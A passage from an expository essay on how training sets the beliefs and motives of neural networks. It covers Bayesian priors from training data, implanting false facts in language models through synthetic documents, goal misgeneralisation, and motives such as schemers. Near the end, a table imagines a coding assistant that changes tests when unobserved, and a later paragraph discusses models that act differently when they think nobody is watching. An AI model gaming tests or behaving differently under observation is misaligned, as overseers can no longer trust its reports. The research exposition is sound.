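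Researchers can also look for a model inside the agent. Richens and Everitt cite a study by Li and colleagues (2022) of a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its internal activations represented the state of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. This is evidence that the network uses the representation, and no theorem about the policy can provide such evidence. Richens and colleagues reply that these methods usually require training a second network to read the activations, so it may be unclear which of the two contains the model. They also argue that assuming a network responds correctly to such alterations comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. These objections have some force against using the methods to prove that models are necessary, but much less against using them to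 learn how a particular network works.

Another limit is that the recovered model describes the environment and not necessarily the agent's beliefs. The model is accurate because the agent is competent. An agent with an excellent model but poor planning may fail too many goals for the procedure to work, and the observer will then underestimate what the agent knows. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model, true or false, if the agent does nearly as well as possible when judged by that model. This result assumes that the agent has a model.

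All these results depend on which goals the agent is tested on. Nayebi writes that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals". A robot whose goals never involve the cellar can be competent without knowing that the cellar exists.

### What remains open about utility

In most of these theorems, the agent is given a goal and pursues it, so the theorems don't show what it would pursue otherwise. An accurate model doesn't limit which goal the agent pursues either, because the model is equally useful for every goal in the same environment. Richens and colleagues compare their procedure with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's reward function from its policy and a model of the environment. Their own procedure infers the model from the policy and the goal. Both procedures need either the goal or the model to infer the other,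 because different combinations of beliefs and utilities can produce the same behaviour.

In Richens and Everitt's setting, by contrast, the utility function stays the same while the environment changes. They assume that the observer knows the utility function, but in a simple case the agent's response to the changes can reveal it. Suppose a machine makes it rain with probability *q* and otherwise keeps the day dry. The umbrella app knows this, so its prior no longer matters. An app with the commuter's stakes of 10 and 2 advises taking the umbrella when *q* exceeds 1/6, and this threshold reveals the ratio of its stakes.

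The second app, with a prior of 50% and stakes of 4 and 3.2, advises taking the umbrella only when *q* exceeds 0.44. The two apps always agree on ordinary days, but when *q* is 0.4, the second advises leaving the umbrella at home, and the commuter loses an average of 2.8 points. She would have rejected this app if she had also scored the apps on days like this. Varying the conditions while keeping the score the same can therefore force an agent to have particular utilities as well as particular beliefs.

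## How training sets the beliefs of neural networks

The umbrella app could hold a false prior because its score depended only on its advice. A neural network that predicts text has less freedom to do this, because its score depends on the probabilities it gives. During *pretraining*, the first stage of a language model's training, the network reads a huge amount of text and gives a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or word fragment). The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A selector of this kind can set an agent's prior by choosing the training data, without writing the prior down.

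### The training distribution as a prior

Suppose a network has to predict coin tosses. For each training sequence, a computer picks a coin at random from some collection and tosses it repeatedly. The network receives the tosses so far and outputs a probability *q* that the next one will be heads. Its *log loss* is −log *q* if the coin lands heads and −log(1 − *q*) if it lands tails. The network is not given the coin's identity, but it has a memory that carries information from one toss to the next.

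Let half the coins be fair and let the other half land heads 90% of the time. In 1,000 training sequences, about 250 with a fair coin and 450 with a biased one start with heads. Of these 700 sequences, 125 + 405 = 530 continue with a second head, a share of *P* = 0.757. After a first head, the network's average loss is therefore

−*P* log *q* − (1 − *P*) log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* = *P*. Bayes' rule gives the same number. After one head, the coin is biased with probability 450/700, or 9/14, so the chance of another head is 9/14 × 0.9 + 5/14 × 0.5 = 0.757. Nobody applied the rule in training. The sequences that begin with a head simply contain fair and biased coins in the proportions that the rule prescribes.

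Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, prove this for any collection of tasks. Let *P(θ)* be the share of task *θ* in the training data. Expected log loss is lowest for the network whose prediction of the next observation *x* is

Σ_θ *P(θ | past)* *P(x | θ, past)*.

This is the average of what the tasks predict, weighted by their posterior probabilities, with the training distribution as the prior. Two networks trained on different coins should therefore draw different conclusions from the same tosses. (The figures are calculated here for illustration.)

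| Biases of the training coins | Before any toss | After 8 heads in 10 | After 80 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Clustered near fair, Beta(10,10) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Training on the evenly spread coins has the same effect as having already seen one head and one tail, so after eight heads in ten tosses the first network gives heads a probability of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. Training on the clustered coins has the same effect as having already seen ten heads and ten tails, so the second network gives heads a probability of (8 + 10)/(10 + 20), or 0.6.

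A poor prior does little harm if it gives the truth some probability. Ortega and colleagues cite a bound on how much more total log loss a Bayesian incurs than someone who knew the task from the start. The excess is at most log(1/*P(θ)*), where *P(θ)* is the prior probability of the true task. If one training coin in 1,000 is of the right kind, the excess never exceeds 6.9 nats, however long the sequence. The bound is infinite for a kind of coin that never occurs in training.

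Training with log loss determines a network's prior only to the extent that the prior affects its predictions during training. Suppose a network sees just two tosses of each coin. If the coins' probabilities of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the network learns to give a second head a probability of 2/3 after a first. It would learn the same prediction if half the coins had a probability of heads of 0.21 and the other half 0.79. But after 8 heads in 10 tosses, the right prediction is 0.75 for the first collection and 0.79 for the second. Training on two tosses doesn't determine which of these the network will give.

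The proof also assumes that the network can represent the best predictor and that training finds it. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states. The states formed a grid, with one position for each count of heads and tails, so heads-tails and tails-heads led to nearly the same position. A hand-written Bayesian predictor would store the same two counts. But the training objective does not require the smallest possible memory, and separate runs can produce different internal mechanisms for the same predictions.

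In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the claim on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, chosen because their exact Bayesian solutions are known. They trained ten networks on each task. The networks' predictions were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones. On the bandits, the networks earned essentially the same reward as the Bayesian solution, which requires balancing trying an arm to learn about it against using the better one.

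They also compared the computations by training one network to translate the Bayesian agent's memory states into those of the trained network, and another to translate in the opposite direction. An agent that continued from the translated states gave nearly the same outputs. Comparing the states themselves gives weaker evidence, because on many tasks the states of untrained networks matched about as well. An untrained network's memory also reflects what it has seen, although the network cannot yet use this to predict.

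### When a network departs from its training prior

A real training set contains a finite number of tasks, and its designers usually want the network to handle others too. A perfect Bayesian with the training prior would handle those other tasks badly. Suppose *y* equals *x* times an unknown slope, plus noise with a variance of 0.25, and the only slopes in training are −1 and 2. The network then sees ten examples in which *x* and *y* are both 1. A slope of 2 fits them poorly, but −1 fits far worse, so the Bayesian becomes almost certain that the slope is 2. A Bayesian who expected slopes to follow a standard normal distribution would estimate 10/(10 + 0.25), or 0.98, a method statisticians call *ridge regression*.

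*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested which of the two a network would learn. The researchers used *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, and studied *in-context learning*, in which a network learns a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Each task had eight slopes, drawn from a normal distribution, and the network saw up to 16 examples. The researchers varied the number of distinct tasks in the training data.

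With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the Bayesian with the training prior and failed on new tasks. With more tasks it began to depart from that prior, and with about 32,000 it handled new tasks as well as ridge regression. The researchers also varied how many sequences the network saw from each task. More sequences per task should bring the network closer to the training prior, and they did when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Above the threshold, more sequences per task moved the network towards ridge regression, even though this left its training loss higher than it could have been.

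Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was unable to store so many tasks precisely. They compared it with a Bayesian whose prior blurred each training task by the most helpful amount, and the network still did better on new tasks. Training a smaller network for four times as long did not move the threshold either. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold, so they suspected that something in the learning process has a similar effect even without an explicit penalty.

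Their title calls the result "non-Bayesian", but Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that both solutions are Bayesian and differ only in the prior. The prior of a *memorising* predictor covers only the training tasks, while that of a *generalising* predictor covers the whole distribution those tasks came from. In three settings (drawing balls from urns, regression and classification), networks moved between the two as the number of tasks and the length of training changed.

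Wurgaft and colleagues model pretraining as weighting two predictors, each of which gains weight by fitting the data and loses it by being complex. A list of 64 urns is short and knowing it helps prediction a lot, whereas a list of 30,000 is long and helps little, because so many urns nearly cover the full range. In their model, the network's output is the weighted average of the two predictors. With three fitted parameters and no access to the networks' weights, the model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

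The model also explains why, with an intermediate number of tasks, a network first generalises and later memorises. The simpler predictor has the advantage at first, but the memoriser fits the data slightly better, and this difference adds up as the data accumulate. The time until the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, so the networks above Raventós and colleagues' threshold might also have memorised eventually, though quadrupling the training time gave no sign of it.

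The prior of a trained network depends on both the data and the learning process. Recent theoretical work mostly accepts that trained networks approximate Bayesian inference, and studies how closely they do so. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) specifies the training prior completely and compares a transformer's loss with the exact Bayesian loss on the same sequences. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) derives guarantees that also cover priors in which extreme tasks are fairly common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that in-context learning is efficient on familiar kinds of task but inherits the assumptions of the pretraining mixture.

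### Implanting beliefs with documents

Nobody can list the tasks in the text that a language model reads or write down the model's prior, but a developer can add text. In *synthetic document finetuning*, another language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and similar documents that presuppose a false claim, and the developer trains the model further on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how closely the results resemble real belief. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a total cost of about $80, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

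The researchers measured the depth of a belief in three ways. The first was whether the model used the claim in tasks that did not mention it. A model trained to believe that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven, describe bakery safety rules or estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The second was whether the belief survived a challenge. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The third was whether *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, classified the claim as true.

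Two other methods did worse. A persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation also made the model use the claim in its work, but the model often gave it up when challenged. Editing the weights where the network seemed to store the fact produced no coherent belief. Beliefs from synthetic documents mostly held, though how well depended on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

| Type of claim | Example | Under challenge | Could the strictest probe tell it from a true claim? |
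|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually held | No |
| Event within the period of that data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually held | For 2 of 5 claims |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Yes |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

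The model trained on a false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems and adjusted its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false.

Longer reasoning did little to change a model's belief in implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues had another model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and urged it to look for contradictions. It changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F. The researchers caution that current training may not teach models to question what they firmly believe, and that future training might. In tests of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, though, the larger ones believed the implanted claims at least as firmly as the smaller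 ones.

The probe results are limited evidence of whether the model believes the implanted claims. Ordinary probes, trained to separate true general knowledge from false, classified most implanted claims as true. They did the same for claims that the model had only read in its instructions and would abandon under pressure, so passing this test shows little. The researchers also used stricter probes on a smaller model, searching for any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. Finding such a direction does not prove disbelief, because the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary text does, and a probe could have detected traces of those words.

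In some respects the models revised their beliefs as a Bayesian would. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim predicted well whether training would make the model believe it, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation on most measures. Belief usually appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though more documents helped instill the blatant falsehoods. Training on paraphrases of a single text was enough for the model to repeat the claim when asked about it directly, but the model applied the claim widely only after training on many kinds of document.

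In other respects the model did not behave like a Bayesian reader, who gives more weight to reliable sources. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removing them, had no clear effect on the model's beliefs. The researchers also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the blatant falsehoods, although the model easily identified such documents as untrustworthy when asked.

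The training objective helps explain this. It scores the network on how well it predicts the words of each document, and a network that takes the claim to be true predicts them well with or without the notice. A network that treats the claim only as something such documents contain might predict them equally well and get the same score. When Slocum and colleagues instead trained a model on conversations in which it was instructed to *pretend* that the claim was true, the belief disappeared once they removed the instructions. A network could therefore learn different things from the same documents, and the learning process determines which it learns.

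The method needs a new round of training for every claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any claim placed between special markers in its instructions. They generated about 10,000 false claims and trained the model on documents about each, with the claim between the markers at the top. They then tested the model on claims it had never seen, counting a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim and did not mention its instructions as the source.

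By this measure, belief on simple questions rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The starting figure is low partly because the definition is strict. The original model often went along with a claim, but it nearly always said where the claim came from. The new model was easier to talk out of its beliefs than models trained on a single claim.

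This training teaches the model how to treat one kind of evidence, so the designer sets part of its updating rule, which is more general than a single belief. As in the regression experiments, the model generalized better to new cases when training was more varied. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning its instructions, which raised the scores further. They warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because they had trained the model on almost the same thing they were measuring.

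### Whether training fixes motives as well

Researchers have begun to use such documents to teach models more than facts. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) trains models on synthetic documents that describe patterns of behaviour. After pretraining, though, developers use other methods, including reinforcement learning, to shape most of what a model does. In reinforcement learning, the selector can score what the agent does but not why it does it.

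*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can happen when a feature of the environment coincides with reward in training but not elsewhere. Suppose a robot is rewarded for delivering parcels to the reception desk, and in every training building a clock hangs above the desk. A robot that heads for desks and one that heads for clocks earn the same reward. In a new building where the clock hangs in the canteen, the robot that heads for clocks navigates there efficiently and leaves the parcel in the wrong place.

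A robot that competently pursues the wrong goal fails differently from an incompetent one, which would get lost. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the distinction matters. Suppose an agent plans with a model of how the world works and a separate estimate of what is rewarding. A better model of the world reduces ordinary mistakes, but if the estimate of reward is wrong, it only makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong thing.

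More varied training can help. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) restates the conditions for the failure as insufficiently diverse training or a substitute goal that correlates with the intended one. If some training buildings had clocks in different places, the robot that heads for clocks would lose reward. But a designer would have to think of clocks as a possible goal before she could vary them, and some differences in motive are much harder to expose.

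*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, such as motives and habits, each of which influences behaviour in some contexts. Training strengthens a pattern if the behaviour it produces causes the pattern to be reinforced, so we should expect trained systems to contain patterns that bring about their own selection. Several very different motives meet this condition. A system may want reward for its own sake, or whatever else gets it selected. It may have an unrelated long-term goal and behave well in training because this preserves its influence (researchers call such a system a *schemer*). Or it may have a patchwork of motives that each work well in the situations where they arose.

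These motives can produce the same behavior in training and different behavior later. In an invented example, a coding assistant gets a reward when its programs pass a set of tests, and during training the graders always notice if it tampers with the tests.

| What moves the assistant | During training | When it could change the tests unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The user's program should work | Writes working code | Writes working code |
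| It should get a high score | Writes working code | Changes the tests |
| A long-term goal, which needs the developers' trust | Writes working code | Does whichever serves the goal |
| A patchwork of habits | Writes working code | Depends on which habit the situation sets off |

The later post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out an important process, a system's reflection on its own motives, which might change them without further selection.

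### Whether the learning process favours some motives

The learning process may reach some motives much more easily than others, making them more likely even when all earn equal reward. Mallen and Shlegeris accept this and call such tendencies a prior. A commenter on their post suggested that thinking more about this prior would be more fruitful than thinking more about selection.

The regression experiments show that such tendencies exist and can be strong enough to outweigh a difference in training loss. The networks that solved new tasks had settled on a solution with a higher training loss than the alternative. But Wurgaft and colleagues' account suggests that even a small difference in fit can eventually outweigh a preference for simple solutions, because the preference stays fixed while differences in fit accumulate.

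Suppose, for illustration, that each round of training multiplies the influence of each motive in the delivery robot by the average reward it earns, and that the learning process initially favours clocks over desks by 1,000 to 1. If the clock hangs somewhere other than above the desk in 1% of the buildings, the robot earns an average of 0.99 by following clocks and 1 by following desks, and the two motives have equal influence after about 690 rounds. If the clock always hangs above the desk, the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1. The learning process therefore matters most for motives that always earn the same reward in training, including those in the table.

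It is much harder to say which motives training favours. In the regression problem, researchers could write down both solutions and estimate their complexity. Nobody can do this for a wish to help the user or a wish for a high score. A wish for a high score seems simple because it applies to every task in the same way. But pretraining on human text gives a model a lot of material about helpful people, so a wish to help might need only a small change to the network. Training might also favour a collection of habits, which needs no unifying goal.

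One objection in the discussion was that the methods that shape motives most directly use natural text, whereas reward is abstract. If so, the selection of behaviour may matter less than what the text describes. The reply was that this is partly true, but that much of the training meant to make models behave well uses reinforcement learning, and that the selection model also covers other routes, such as a model generating data for its own further training. The results on implanted beliefs give the objection some support, since text changed what models treated as true, most easily when they already found the claim plausible. A motive that suits the character a model learned in pretraining may likewise be easier to instil. But Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and note that they did not study values.

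*From personas to intentions* calls for evidence that distinguishes between competing explanations of a model's motives, because training might improve its results on behavioural tests without changing its motives. Implanted beliefs could supply some of that evidence. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test should behave differently once it believes that nobody is testing it. This is partly why Sutradhar and Roger wanted a way to change beliefs that takes few resources. Their first attempts to use it in such tests failed because the small models they studied often acted as if ordinary staged scenarios were real, so the implanted belief added nothing. More capable models may be more suspicious. The method would then be more useful but also harder to apply, because those models might find it implausible that nobody is watching, and training implants implausible claims least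 reliably.
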